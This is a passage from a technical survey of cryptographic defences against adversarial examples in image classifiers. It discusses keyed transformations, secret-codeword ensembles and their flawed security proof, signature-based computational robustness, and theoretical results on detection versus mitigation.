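Each query reveals whether one of the 256 byte values is a separator. An attacker can therefore recover the whole key with 256 queries, even though there are 2²⁵⁶ possible sets of separators, too many to try. A combination lock with four dials has the same weakness if each dial clicks at the right digit, because a thief then needs at most 40 tries instead of up to 10,000.

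The verification oracle in the forgery game also answers only yes or no. This is safe because the oracle rejects a 128-bit tag with one wrong bit just as it rejects a random string, so the forger learns nothing from a near miss. A detector, however, has to treat similar traffic similarly to be useful. Its answers therefore tend to show whether part of a guess is right, and an attacker can use them to recover the key piece by piece.

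A related attack succeeded against Anagram, another detector, which looks for unusual short sequences of bytes. Its randomised version uses a secret mask to divide each packet into parts before scoring them. Pastrana Portillo's doctoral thesis, *Attacks Against Intrusion Detection Networks* (2014), recovered the mask in two phases. The attacker first constructs a packet that the detector only just accepts, then makes small changes to it. Whether the detector accepts a changed packet depends on where the mask divides it, so the attacker can work out the divisions from the results.

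*Randomized anagram revisited*, a paper on the same attack, reports that an attacker could recover the secret mask after a short period of interaction. It also reports that knowing the mask made evasion easier than against Anagram without randomisation.

These attacks refute the argument that a key is secure because there are many possible keys. Taran and colleagues relied on this argument three years after the KIDS attack appeared. The attacks don't prove that every keyed classifier leaks, because they exploited how each detector used its key, and the paper on Anagram also discusses a simple countermeasure.

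### Keys for larger images

Shuffling every pixel across the whole image destroys so much of its structure that accuracy falls sharply on harder collections such as CIFAR-10. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, addressed this by transforming small blocks and leaving each block in its place. They trained and tested the network on the transformed images, and tried three transformations:

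- Pixel Shuffling reorders the values within each block.
- Bit Flipping inverts some of the values, as in a photographic negative. *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2022) lists it as the negative/positive transformation.
- FFX Encryption replaces values using a cipher whose output has the same format as its input.

FFX Encryption with 4×4-pixel blocks gave the best results. The attack had an L∞ budget of 8/255, and the figures are accuracy in per cent.

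| Dataset | Ordinary network, no attack | Keyed network, no attack | Keyed network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.45 | 92.30 | 91.48 |
| ImageNet | 73.70 | 72.18 | 71.43 |

AprilPyone and Kiya concluded that their defence outperforms adversarial training, which had kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at nearly the same perturbation budget in tests by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the attacker in those tests knew everything about the classifier, whereas the attacker on the keyed network lacked the key.

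Two of the three transformations, reordering values and inverting them, hide adversarial examples from attackers without the key but give no reason to expect fewer such examples. Both leave the distance between two images unchanged, so if a small alteration of the transformed image fools the network, undoing the transformation gives an equally small alteration of the original. Anyone with the key can find it by the usual methods.

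The attacker whom AprilPyone and Kiya call white-box has stolen the network's weights and knows the algorithm, but has to run the attack with a key of their own. This is a serious handicap because the stolen network was trained on images transformed with the true key, so its gradients under another key may be a poor guide to its behaviour when deployed. An attacker who knows the algorithm can do better by drawing several keys, training a separate network for each, and looking for an alteration that fools them all. This takes one training run per key. The method again averages over random draws, but of keys instead of noise, and it aims directly at a high p.

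An attacker who has stolen the weights can also check guesses at the key in private, since the right key makes the network label ordinary images correctly. A colour block of two by two pixels contains 12 values, which can be shuffled in about 479 million ways, few enough for a computer to try one by one. A block of four by four pixels contains 48 values, which can be shuffled in about 10⁶¹ ways, but the attacker may not need to try them all if a nearly correct key gives nearly correct labels. AprilPyone and Kiya included attacks that try to estimate the key, and reported that accuracy under adaptive attacks stayed close to accuracy on ordinary images.

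Their strongest assumption is that the attacker never sees the network's output under the correct key. Even the black-box attacks query the network with the attacker's own key. In EV-CSA's terms, they replaced the Classify oracle with one for a different classifier.

AprilPyone and Kiya's tests assume that an attacker cannot get answers computed with the correct key. Whether this is realistic depends on who applies the key, and they describe two arrangements. In the first, users of an online image-recognition service must send the key with each request. An outsider without the key gets no useful answer, but a customer who has it can attack freely. In the second, which they suggest for self-driving cars, the provider keeps the key and the system applies it to every input. Anyone who can show such a system a picture and observe its reaction therefore has the access that the tests ruled out.

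## A security proof for a randomised ensemble

Taran and colleagues, and AprilPyone and Kiya, supported their keyed classifiers with test results. In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) designed a classifier with a secret key and gave a security proof by reduction. According to their theorem, anyone who can defeat the classifier under certain limits on queries can also defeat a much simpler one without querying it at all. In a doctoral thesis, *Cryptographic approaches to security and optimization in machine learning*, Shi (2020) revised the proof and added tests.

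### Random splits of the classes

The classifier is an ensemble of M networks, each of which only chooses between + and −. Suppose there are N classes. (In EV-CSA, N counted samples, but in this section it counts classes.) The owner builds the ensemble as follows:

1. Draw up a table with a row for each class and a column for each network, and fill every cell with + or − by tossing a fair coin. The row of a class is its codeword.
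2. For each column, relabel every training image with the sign that the column gives its class, and train a two-class network on the result.
3. Keep the table secret. The training data and the training method can be public.

To label an image, the ensemble runs all M networks and writes the signs of their outputs in a row. It then finds the codeword that differs from this row in the fewest places. If the number of differences is below Mr, where r is a threshold between 0 and 1/3, the ensemble outputs that codeword's class. Otherwise it abstains.

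Thomas Dietterich and Ghulum Bakiri introduced codewords for classes in the 1990s so that an ensemble could tolerate mistakes by a few of its networks. Shi and colleagues made the codewords completely random and kept them secret. The table of codewords is a fixed key, so the ensemble is deterministic, and replacing the key means retraining all M networks. Users see only the final label, so attackers cannot use a single network's outputs to train a substitute for that network.

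### Four classes and six networks

Suppose the coin tosses produce this table:

| Class | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ | f₅ | f₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | + | + | − | + | − | − |
| Dog | − | + | + | − | − | − |
| Frog | + | − | + | + | − | + |
| Truck | − | − | − | + | + | − |

The first network learns to separate cats and frogs from dogs and trucks, and the fourth separates dogs from everything else. With r = 0.3, Mr is 1.8, so the ensemble accepts a codeword with at most one difference. An attacker who starts from a picture of a cat could get these results:

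| Networks that the alteration flips | Signs | Nearest codeword | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | + + − + − − | Cat, no differences | Cat |
| f₁ | − + − + − − | Cat, one difference | Cat |
| f₁ and f₃ | − + + + − − | Dog, one difference | Dog |
| f₄ and f₆ | + + − − − + | Cat, two differences | Abstains |

Flipping two networks works only if some other codeword differs from the cat's in both places. The attacker does not know which pairs qualify, but in such a small table 9 of the 15 pairs do. Longer codewords make the task harder. With M = 200 and r = 0.05, two codewords differ in about 100 places, and the ensemble accepts at most nine differences. The attacker then has to flip at least 91 of those 100 networks and leave nearly all the others unchanged.

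### Counting an abstention as a failed attack

Under Shi and colleagues' definition, an attack succeeds only if the ensemble outputs a wrong class, so an abstention counts as a failed attack. This suits a face-recognition lock, which stays shut if it does not recognise anyone. It suits a self-driving car less well, because failing to read a stop sign can be as dangerous as misreading it. Whether it suits an upload filter depends on what the owner does with pictures that the ensemble does not label. If the filter lets them through, the attacker needs only an abstention. The 2020 rules of EV-CSA would count an abstention as a success in an untargeted attack, since the output differs from the original image's label.

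A classifier that always abstained would be secure but useless, like one that labels every image "7", so Shi and colleagues count abstentions on ordinary images as errors. This limits how small r can be, because the ensemble abstains on many honest users' images if r is below the usual error rate of the individual networks.

### Two challenges and an assumption

The reduction connects two games. The simpler one concerns a single random network. The attacker receives an image x of class y, chooses a target class t and produces an altered image x′ within the distortion budget. The network comes from a random column in which y has the sign + and t has −, while the other N − 2 classes get random signs. The attacker cannot query it. The attack has a failure rate of at most δ if

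Pr[ f(x′) ≠ f(x) ] > 1 − δ

where the probability is over the random signs. (In Randomized Squeezing, δ was the magnitude of the noise.)

The other game concerns the whole ensemble and has two rounds:

1. The attacker submits Q queries in one batch and receives the ensemble's answers.
2. The attacker uses the answers to produce x′. The success probability p is the probability, over the random table, that the ensemble gives x′ a wrong class and does not abstain.

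The queries are non-adaptive, meaning that the attacker must choose all of them before seeing any answer.

Shi and colleagues assume that the single network is hard to attack. More precisely, for every c > 0 there is a number N₀ such that, with N₀ or more classes, no permitted x′ flips the random network with probability above

1 − 1/N^c

The failure rate may therefore shrink as the number of classes N grows, but more slowly than any power of 1/N. For example, a constant failure rate of 0.1 meets the condition for c = 1 from 10 classes upwards and for c = 0.5 from 100 upwards. Since N₀ can be any number, the assumption implies nothing about a particular dataset such as CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The theorem also works with a value of δ measured for a fixed number of classes, which is more useful in practice.

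The assumption covers every permitted alteration, however long an attacker would need to find it. The protection comes from random signs that the attacker does not know when choosing x′. Unlike the security of a MAC, it does not depend on a hard computational problem. The assumption has to exclude alterations that turn the picture into a genuine member of the target class, since these should change the network's classification.

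### From the ensemble to a single network

Suppose that an attack A defeats the ensemble, and that someone wants to use A against a single network f that they cannot query. The reduction has three steps:

1. Draw M − 1 more columns and train a network on each. Anyone can do this with the public data and training method.
2. Run A and answer its queries with these M − 1 networks, leaving out f.
3. Submit the altered image that A produces as the attack on f.

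This works if leaving out one network hardly ever changes an answer. In that case, A produces the same image as it would against the full ensemble, and it learns almost nothing about any single column from the answers. The M networks therefore respond to the altered image like M independent coin tosses. The last part of the proof relies on this independence.

Take an original image that the individual networks label correctly, and fix a target class t. In about half of the columns, y and t have the same sign, so the altered image may match t's codeword there without flipping anything. In the other half, a match requires a flip, which fails with probability at least δ. Each network therefore disagrees with t's codeword with probability at least δ/2. The expected number of disagreements is at least Mδ/2, and the attacker needs fewer than Mr. If r is below δ/2, Hoeffding's inequality, which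 limits how far a sum of independent outcomes is likely to stray from its average, bounds the attacker's chance by

exp( −2M(δ/2 − r)² )

For M = 200, δ = 0.4 and r = 0.05, there are at least 40 disagreements on average, while the ensemble tolerates at most nine. The bound is e⁻⁹, or about 0.00012.

This covers only one target class, and the attacker succeeds with any of the N − 1 wrong ones. Shi and colleagues include the factor N − 1 at an intermediate step of the proof but then lose it. Shi's thesis repeats the omission. The bound should be

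p ≤ (N − 1) · exp( −2M(δ/2 − r)² )

With ten classes, this raises 0.00012 to 0.0011. About 49 more networks would undo the increase, so the correction matters little for large ensembles. It matters more for the ensembles in the thesis, which had 128 networks for MNIST and 32 for CIFAR-10. The table uses r = 0.05 throughout.

| Networks M | Failure rate δ | Published bound | Corrected bound, ten classes |
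|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4 | 0.00012 | 0.0011 |
| 200 | 0.3 | 0.018 | 0.16 |
| 128 | 0.4 | 0.0032 | 0.028 |
| 32 | 0.4 | 0.24 | None |

In the last row, the corrected formula gives a bound above 1, which doesn't limit the attack's chance of success. Adding networks helps only if the outputs for the altered image differ from the target codeword more often than r allows. If they differ less often, a larger ensemble makes the attack more reliable, because the number of differences is more likely to stay below the threshold.

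### How much the answers reveal about one network

The reduction also has to show that a single network hardly ever affects an answer. A network can change the answer only if the other M − 1 networks leave the ensemble exactly on the border between accepting a class and abstaining. Reversing all the signs in a column reverses the network's output, so each network is equally likely to output + or −. Shi and colleagues conclude that every row of M − 1 signs is equally likely, and they bound the probability of being on a border by counting the rows that are. With ten classes, M = 200 and r = 0.05, the formula in Shi's thesis gives about 5 × 10⁻⁴³ for each query and network.

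This argument contains a more serious error than the missing factor. The answers depend closely on the random codewords, even though each possible row of answers is equally likely when the answers are considered alone. Training makes the networks give a picture of a cat the signs in the cat's codeword, whatever those signs are. If the answers were independent of the codewords, they would almost never come close to any codeword, and the ensemble would abstain on nearly every ordinary image.

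The true probability can be much larger. Suppose each network disagrees with a certain codeword 5 per cent of the time on some query. The probability that exactly nine of the other 199 networks disagree is then 0.13, and in that case the remaining network decides whether the ensemble answers or abstains. An attacker can find such queries before submitting anything, so even a whole batch of them is non-adaptive. To find one, the attacker can train some networks on random splits, blend a picture of a cat with another picture, and adjust the blend until about 5 per cent of the networks disagree with the sign for "cat".

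This is not yet an attack, because the table contains 2,000 random signs with ten classes and 200 networks, and one answer reveals little about them. An attacker would still need a way to turn many borderline answers into an adversarial example. But the proof does not establish the independence it needs for such queries. If the attacker makes no queries, the condition holds exactly, because x′ cannot depend on the secret table. The corrected bound is therefore sound against attackers who only transfer examples from their own models. Its extension to a batch of queries, the main purpose of the reduction, remains unproved.

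### Attackers who choose the next query after each answer

Even a repaired proof would not cover attacks in which each answer helps the attacker choose the next query. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* that existing black-box attacks use such repeated querying, transfer, or both.

Shi mentions the boundary attack, which starts from an image that already gets a wrong label and moves it gradually towards the original, keeping only moves that leave the label wrong. It needs at least 10,000 adaptive queries. Each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so an attacker cannot submit them all in advance. Even a search of 20 steps with two possible answers at each step can follow about a million paths.

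Attacks that train a substitute need fewer rounds. The attacker trains a first model on public data, uses it to generate new images, asks the target to label them and retrains the model on the answers. Each round can contain many queries. The theorem covers one round but not a second, because the attacker generates the second round's images with a model that has been trained on the target's earlier answers.

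### Tests of the assumption

To test the assumption on CIFAR-10, Shi trained 40 random binary classifiers and measured how often altered images flipped their outputs. Two attacks generated the images, each with an L∞ budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255. Projected gradient descent takes repeated small steps along the gradient and keeps the image within the budget. The second attack was a momentum version, in which each step also depends on the direction of earlier ones. Both attacks used an ordinary ten-class network as the substitute. For each pair of original and target classes, Shi counted only the classifiers that put the two classes on opposite sides, about 20 of the 40.

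For most pairs, the assumption held for most test images, since the probability of a flip stayed clearly below 1. It failed for many images when the target was "frog". Shi and colleagues had already seen this in 2019 with cats, deer and dogs, and attributed it to these animals' resemblance to frogs. In the thesis, Shi suggested instead that frogs are so distinctive that a network learns to detect them separately, whichever other classes share their sign.

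An assumption that holds for most pairs isn't enough, because the attacker chooses the target. Someone with a picture of a deer can aim for "frog" and ignore the eight harder targets. The thesis's explanation also raises a doubt about using many classes. Random groups of classes have little in common, so a network may have to recognise each class separately before it can assign a sign. An alteration that sets off the detector for the target class would then flip almost every network. More classes would make the groups more arbitrary, which could lower the failure rate instead of keeping it high. Neither the 2019 paper nor the thesis tested more than ten classes.

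With about 20 classifiers per pair, the measurements for individual images are also imprecise. A measured failure rate of 0.4 has a standard error of 0.11. If the true rate is 0.3, the corrected bound for 200 networks rises from 0.0011 to 0.16. Even if an alteration flips all 20 classifiers, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14 per cent.

The 2019 results on MNIST were better for the defender. The fast gradient sign method, with a budget of 0.3, succeeded most often when altering a 1 towards a 7, and even these images changed a random classifier's prediction only 14 per cent of the time on average. But this attack takes a single step, so it is a weak test of an assumption about every permitted alteration.

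None of these attacks targeted random binary classifiers. An attacker could instead train networks on random splits and target them all at once, as with AprilPyone and Kiya's keys. The number of codewords grows exponentially with the number of classes, which led Shi and colleagues to argue that nobody can try them all, but with ten classes only 256 splits put y and t on opposite sides. The attacker could train a network for every one, which is only twice the number in the MNIST ensemble. An evaluator would have to run this attack, or a smaller version with a sample of the splits, to measure δ convincingly.

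### Ten rounds of queries

Shi and colleagues also tested the complete ensemble against an attack from CleverHans, a public library of attacks. The attack trained a substitute model using queries, then applied the fast gradient sign method to it. Shi reports ten rounds of queries, so the theorem does not cover this attack. When r was small, the ensemble did well but lost some accuracy on ordinary images.

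Part of this success comes from counting abstentions as correct under attack. At r = 0 the ensemble abstains on every image, so it has perfect accuracy under attack and zero accuracy on ordinary images. As r falls towards zero, accuracy under attack rises whether or not the secret table protects anything. Reporting wrong labels, abstentions and correct labels separately would be more informative.

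The attack was also weak. It altered each image in one step, using a simple two-layer substitute network much less capable than the networks in the CIFAR-10 ensemble. The library could not handle abstentions, so the ensemble always gave a class during the queries, and the researchers applied the threshold only afterwards. The attacker therefore never learned where the ensemble starts to abstain. More recent attacks optimise an image against several substitute models at once. *TransferBench* (2025), a comparison of such attacks, warns that their inventors tested them under overly favourable conditions, so their published success rates do not show how well they would work against this ensemble.

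### Later ensembles with public codewords

Apparently nobody has published an attack on Shi and colleagues' hidden table or extended their proof to adaptive queries. Later researchers kept the codewords but made them public. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) tested ensembles with random codewords against attackers who knew everything about them. These ensembles never abstained. The table shows each model's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the most successful such attack, with an L∞ budget of 0.031.

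| Model | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| 16 binary networks, early layers shared in groups of four | 88.5 | 1.4 |
| 16 binary networks, early layers shared in pairs | 87.5 | 7.1 |
| 16 separate binary networks | 85.8 | 26.4 |

Separate networks, which Shi and colleagues also used, were much harder to fool at the same time than networks with shared layers, but the attacker still defeated the best of these ensembles on most images. An owner whose secret table leaked should expect a similar weakness, although abstaining might stop some attacks.

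Philippon and Gagné also describe how Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke an older defence, whose codewords were public, in 2020. The attack reduced the defence's accuracy from the published 57.4 per cent to below 5 per cent by computing gradients directly from the networks' outputs, bypassing later calculations that had hidden the useful gradients. In *Contrastive ECOC*, Chou and Chen (2025) learned the codewords from the training data instead of drawing them at random. Their best result on CIFAR-10 against projected gradient descent was 14.51 per cent.

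Adversarial training may help, but it could conflict with the abstention threshold. Philippon and Gagné report that ensembles became more robust when each binary network was trained on adversarial examples made for that network alone. Shi advises against adversarial training for the hidden-table ensemble because it makes the individual networks err more often on ordinary images. The owner then has to raise r to keep the ensemble from abstaining too often, and a larger r weakens the bound.

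## Definitions that bound the attacker's computing power

Anyone with unlimited time can forge a MAC tag by trying every key. Cryptographers still call the MAC secure because no real attacker could finish the search. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) asked whether a classifier could be secure in the same sense. Adversarial examples might exist within the distortion budget but do no harm if finding one took too long.

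### Robustness against every efficient attacker

Garg and colleagues define the idea with a game between an attacker and a challenger, who runs the game:

1. The challenger draws labelled examples and trains a classifier on them.
2. The challenger draws one new example, an input x with its label y, and gives both to the attacker.
3. The attacker may query the classifier and draw more examples, and then outputs x′.
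4. The attacker wins if x′ is within the budget ε of x and the classifier gives it a label other than y.

The classifier may also output a star to signal that it has detected tampering. An attack fails if the altered input gets a star, but a star for an unaltered input counts as an error. An attacker who changes nothing wins whenever the classifier is wrong about x, so the best attacker's chance of winning is at least the ordinary error rate.

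A classifier is computationally robust with risk at most α if, for every attacker A whose size is polynomial in the input length n,

Pr[A wins] ≤ α + negl(n)

The size of an attacker is the number of logic gates in a circuit that carries out the attack, and negl(n) is a negligible quantity, as in the definition of an unforgeable MAC. The three definitions of security cover different attackers:

| Definition | Attackers covered | Requirement |
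|---|---|---|
| EV-CSA, 2020 version | One named attack | Much less success, or much more distortion, than without the defence |
| Computational robustness | Every attacker of polynomial size | Wins with probability at most α + negl(n) |
| Robustness against unlimited attackers | Every attacker | Wins with probability at most α |

Suppose a classifier mislabels 2 per cent of ordinary inputs, and 30 per cent of inputs, including those, have a mislabelled version within the budget. The risk against unlimited attackers is 0.3. If efficient attackers can find almost none of the other adversarial examples, the computational risk is about 0.02.

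If a fixed input has an adversarial example, then some short program prints it, even if nobody knows how to write that program. For the 10,000 MNIST test images and a fixed classifier, a table with one altered version of each image holds fewer than eight million pixel values. An attacker who has this table doesn't need to search for adversarial examples. Computational hardness can therefore protect a classifier only if the challenger draws the input after the attacker's program is fixed, and from a set too large for such a table to cover. EV-CSA instead gives the attacker the whole set of images in advance.

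The challenger only has to draw examples, train a classifier and compare labels. If all three steps are efficient, anyone who claims to have broken the classifier can prove it by winning the game.

### A signature inside the input

Garg and colleagues used digital signatures to show that some task has this kind of robustness. A digital signature works like a MAC with two keys. The signer signs a message with a secret signing key, and anyone can check the signature with a public verification key. An efficient attacker who has the verification key and one signed message can't produce a valid signature for a different message.

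The construction starts from any classifier h that has a low error rate α but is vulnerable to small changes. To make one input for the new task:

1. Draw a picture x with its label y from the old task.
2. Generate a new pair of keys.
3. Sign x with the signing key.
4. Encode the verification key with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy for a decoder to recover the key even if some of the encoded bits are wrong.
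5. Output the picture, the signature and the encoded verification key as one input, with the label y. Leave out the signing key.

The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it outputs h(x), and otherwise it outputs a star.

Suppose that the picture has 784 black or white pixels, the signature has 256 bits and the encoded key has 15,000 bits, of which the decoder can correct any 1,500. The attacker may change 1,500 bits anywhere in the input. An efficient attacker could try four things:

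- Changing only the signature leaves the picture as it was, so the classifier outputs h(x) or a star.
- Changing only the picture makes the signature invalid.
- Changing the picture and signing it again requires the signing key.
- Substituting a key pair of the attacker's own takes more than 1,500 changes, because the decoder repairs anything less.

An attacker with unlimited time can replace the signature by brute force. If changing 60 pixels fools h, the attacker changes them and tries the 2²⁵⁶ possible signatures until one is valid. The resulting input differs from the original in at most 316 bits.

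Garg and colleagues prove by reduction that the efficient attacker fails. If an attack wins noticeably more often than h errs on ordinary pictures, then in each extra win it must have produced a different picture with a valid signature under the original key. This is a forgery, so anyone could use the attack to break the signature scheme. The scheme relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, and the construction needs an especially strong kind to keep the signatures short.

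This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier, which uses no hidden noise and doesn't contain the signing key, the only secret. The attacker can run a private copy to predict exactly whether any given alteration will succeed. The classifier is still robust because the attacker can't find an alteration that works.

### Why the task is artificial

In the numerical example, the picture and the signature together have 1,040 bits, so the budget of 1,500 allows the attacker to replace both completely. The attack still fails because the signature protects the picture against every change, visible or invisible, just as a tag protects a payment order. The signature does not make the network h itself any harder to fool.

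Security also depends on the distortion budget. Anyone can generate a key pair, so someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter could alter it, sign it with a new key and upload the result. The classifier would accept the signature and output h's wrong label. In the game, this attack exceeds the budget because the new encoded key differs too much from the original one. A deployed filter has no original to compare against, so it can't enforce the budget.

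A single long-lived signing key would prevent this, but the learner would need the verification key as well as the training examples, and only the signing key's owner could produce new inputs. Garg and colleagues avoided both problems by generating a new key pair for each input. A trusted camera that signed every photograph would still sign a photograph of an altered road sign.

Their second construction does not use the star, so it suits systems that must always give a label. Inputs of class 1 contain n copies of a valid signature, inputs of class 0 contain n copies of an invalid one, and the classifier outputs 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker would have to damage every copy to turn a 1 into a 0, which exceeds the budget. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires one valid signature, which only an attacker with unlimited time can find. The computational risk is negligible and an unlimited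 attacker succeeds half the time, but the task does not resemble image recognition.

The 2019 constructions are still useful as counterexamples. Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody had shown earlier that efficient attackers can find adversarial examples with relatively few changes whenever the parts of an input are statistically independent. The constructions prove that this does not hold for every task. Their inputs include a signature that depends on the rest of the input, so the parts are not independent. Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural tasks such as image classification can benefit.

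They also prove a result in the other direction. If unlimited attackers beat a classifier noticeably more often than efficient ones do, and drawing examples and measuring distances are both efficient, then anyone can generate logic puzzles that almost always have a solution but that no efficient algorithm can solve. Each puzzle combines many searches for an x′ within the budget that the classifier mislabels, which makes it reliably hard. A defender can therefore benefit from the attacker's limited computing power only if finding adversarial examples is hard on typical inputs. It was easy for the image classifiers of 2018, as the attacks on their randomised defences showed.

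### Hardness that obstructs the defender

Cryptography can also make it hard for a defender to find a robust classifier. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) construct a two-class task for which there is a classifier that tolerates distortions about as large as the inputs, but learning the task is computationally hard under a standard cryptographic assumption. The robust classifier in their earlier construction tolerated less distortion, and the hardness result covered only algorithms that learn from statistical queries, which return estimated averages over the data.

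A simplified task of the same kind shows how a pseudorandom generator can cause this. Inputs of class 1 consist of a 1,280-bit output of the generator followed by the digit 1. Inputs of class 0 consist of 1,280 truly random bits followed by the digit 0. A classifier that reads the last digit is always right, and an attacker who flips that digit always defeats it. A robust classifier has to recognise the generator's outputs. With a 128-bit seed, these are so rare among all strings that a random string is almost never close to one, so a classifier that compares the input with all 2¹²⁸ outputs would withstand many changed bits. But any efficient classifier that did the same would break the generator. (In this simplified version, the robust classifier is too slow to run as well as too hard to learn.)

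Garg and colleagues report a general form of the result, which they credit to Bubeck and colleagues and to Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan's *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019). If one-way functions exist, there is a task for which every efficient learning algorithm produces a classifier that an attacker with unlimited computing power almost always defeats by changing only a small share of the input.

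The result assumes an attacker with unlimited time, so it does not rule out robustness against attackers with limited computing power. Garg and colleagues added their digital signatures to such a task, combining the two uses of computational hardness. In the resulting task, no efficient learner can find a classifier that withstands attackers with unlimited time, but a classifier that withstands efficient attackers exists. The same cryptographic assumptions can help either the attacker or the defender, and neither result shows which case applies to photographs.

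### Attacks that look like ordinary inputs

The definitions so far limit the attacker to small distortions of a given input. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) drops this limit and allows any inputs that the defender can't tell from ordinary ones. It studies three schemes. In each, one side sends a batch of inputs, and both sides can draw labelled examples from the task.

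| Scheme | First move | Reply | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial defence | The defender trains a classifier and sends it | The attacker sends a batch, and the defender accepts or flags it | The defender accepts ordinary batches and flags those on which the classifier errs too often |
| Transferable attack | The attacker sends a batch, without having seen the defender's classifier | The defender labels it by any method it can afford | The defender errs too often and can't tell the batch from an ordinary one |
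| Watermark | An owner sends a classifier and a batch | Someone who has the classifier labels the batch | This person errs too often and can't recognise the batch, though someone with the owner's resources could label it correctly |

The defender in the first scheme reveals the complete classifier, so the attacker has white-box access. The attacker and defender have separate limits on circuit size, which bound their computing power.

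To define indistinguishability, Głuch and colleagues use a program B that receives either an ordinary batch or the attacker's batch and outputs one bit. The two are indistinguishable if, for every B of the permitted size,

|Pr[B(ordinary) = 0] − Pr[B(attack) = 0]| ≤ s/2

for a stated constant s. A program that always outputs the same bit has a difference of 0, and one that always recognises the attack has a difference of 1.

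Their main theorem covers classification tasks with two classes. Let S be a circuit size such that a circuit of about √S gates can learn the task. Leaving out logarithmic factors, at least one of these then exists:

- a defence of size S against all attackers smaller than √S;
- a transferable attack of size S that works against all defenders up to size S;
- a watermark of size S that nobody smaller than √S can remove.

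The proof treats the watermark's owner and the person who tries to remove it as players in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Each player chooses among all circuits of size about √S. The game has an equilibrium if the players may choose at random, as the defenders who mixed classifiers did. Richard Lipton and Neal Young had already proved that a random choice among roughly √S circuits comes close enough to the best strategy. The square arises because a circuit that contains all of them has a size of about √S × √S = S.

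If the person removing the watermark does well at equilibrium, their strategy also gives a defence. The defender runs it on the batch and flags the batch if the strategy raises an alarm or if its labels differ too often from the classifier's. If the owner does well, the batch is a watermark if someone with the owner's resources could label it correctly, and a transferable attack otherwise.

The guarantees are weak. The theorem's defence accepts an ordinary batch with probability at least 13/24, or about 54 per cent, and misses an attack with probability at most 11/24, or about 46 per cent. Tossing a coin for each batch would give 50 per cent in both cases. The transferable attack need only succeed with probability 1/8, and a detector's probability of flagging a batch may differ by up to about 0.4 between attacks and ordinary batches. The formal version also guarantees only that one of the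 three schemes exists for at least a third of all input sizes.

### An attack hidden by encryption

Głuch and colleagues also construct a much stronger transferable attack. The inputs are points on a circle, and a hidden line through the centre divides them into two classes. Half of the ordinary inputs are unencrypted points, and half are encrypted with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. The correct answer for an encrypted point is its label, also encrypted.

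Let η be the error rate that the task permits, say 0.01. The attacker works as follows:

1. Collect about 1/η plain examples, here on the order of 100, and estimate the line from them.
2. Pick a random point close to the estimated line.
3. Encrypt it.
4. Send the encrypted point half of the time and an ordinary plain point the other half.

A defender whose circuit size is on the order of 1/η², here 10,000, can estimate the line much more precisely, but still errs on at least about 0.1 per cent of ordinary points (10η²). Nearly all these errors lie close to the line, where the attacker's points are concentrated. The defender therefore errs on about 5 per cent of the attacker's inputs (5η), above the definition's limit of 2 per cent (2η). The defender can't detect the attack by looking for points near the line, because all encrypted points look alike to an efficient program.

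An attacker with fewer resources can therefore defeat every defender within the limit. But the attack raises the error rate only to 5 per cent, whereas the attacks on randomised image classifiers often succeeded on nearly every image. The task also falls outside the main theorem, which assumes a single correct label, because one label has many valid encryptions.

Transferable attacks are impossible for some tasks. If the true labelling belongs to a class of limited VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way), a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Any transferable attack yields a pair of distributions that differ greatly but that no circuit of the permitted size can tell apart, so these attacks require a task with some cryptographic hardness.

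### Flagging an attack or answering it correctly

A defender who can't recognise an attack might still give the right answer. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, define this as defence by mitigation and compare it with defence by detection. Both take three rounds:

1. The defender trains a model f and sends it to the attacker, but may keep some information private.
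2. The attacker sends a batch of inputs.
3. In detection, the defender accepts or flags the batch, and f's answers count. In mitigation, the defender may also replace f's answers with new ones.

The attacker and the defender both run in polynomial time, and each may draw only a limited number of examples. A successful defence must accept ordinary batches with high probability, and its answers to a batch it accepts must have a low error rate.

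For classification, a defender can turn a detector into a mitigator and a mitigator into a detector. Given a detector, the defender returns f's labels together with the detector's verdict. Given a mitigator, the defender compares its labels with f's and flags the batch if they differ on more than a fraction 4η of the inputs. The comparison works because each input has only one correct label, so two mostly correct sets of labels must mostly agree. It fails for generative tasks, where two good translations of a sentence may have few words in common.

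The main theorem gives a generative task where mitigation is possible and detection is not. It assumes that three cryptographic tools exist: a special form of homomorphic encryption, signatures that nobody can forge, and short proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of a claim. Each input has a difficulty level k and contains a proof that k different signatures exist. Signatures come only from the examples. A correct answer is another valid input at level k + √k or higher, so answering an input at level k takes about k examples. Half of all inputs are encrypted.

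Suppose f was trained on 10,000 examples and can answer inputs up to level 10,000. The attacker starts with an input at level 1 and feeds each of f's answers back to f as the next input. After about 200 calls, f produces an input that it cannot answer. The attacker encrypts this input, which then looks like any other encrypted input, so no efficient detector can flag it without also flagging ordinary ones. The attack needs only a constant number of examples, and detection fails even if the detector can draw far more examples than the trainer did.

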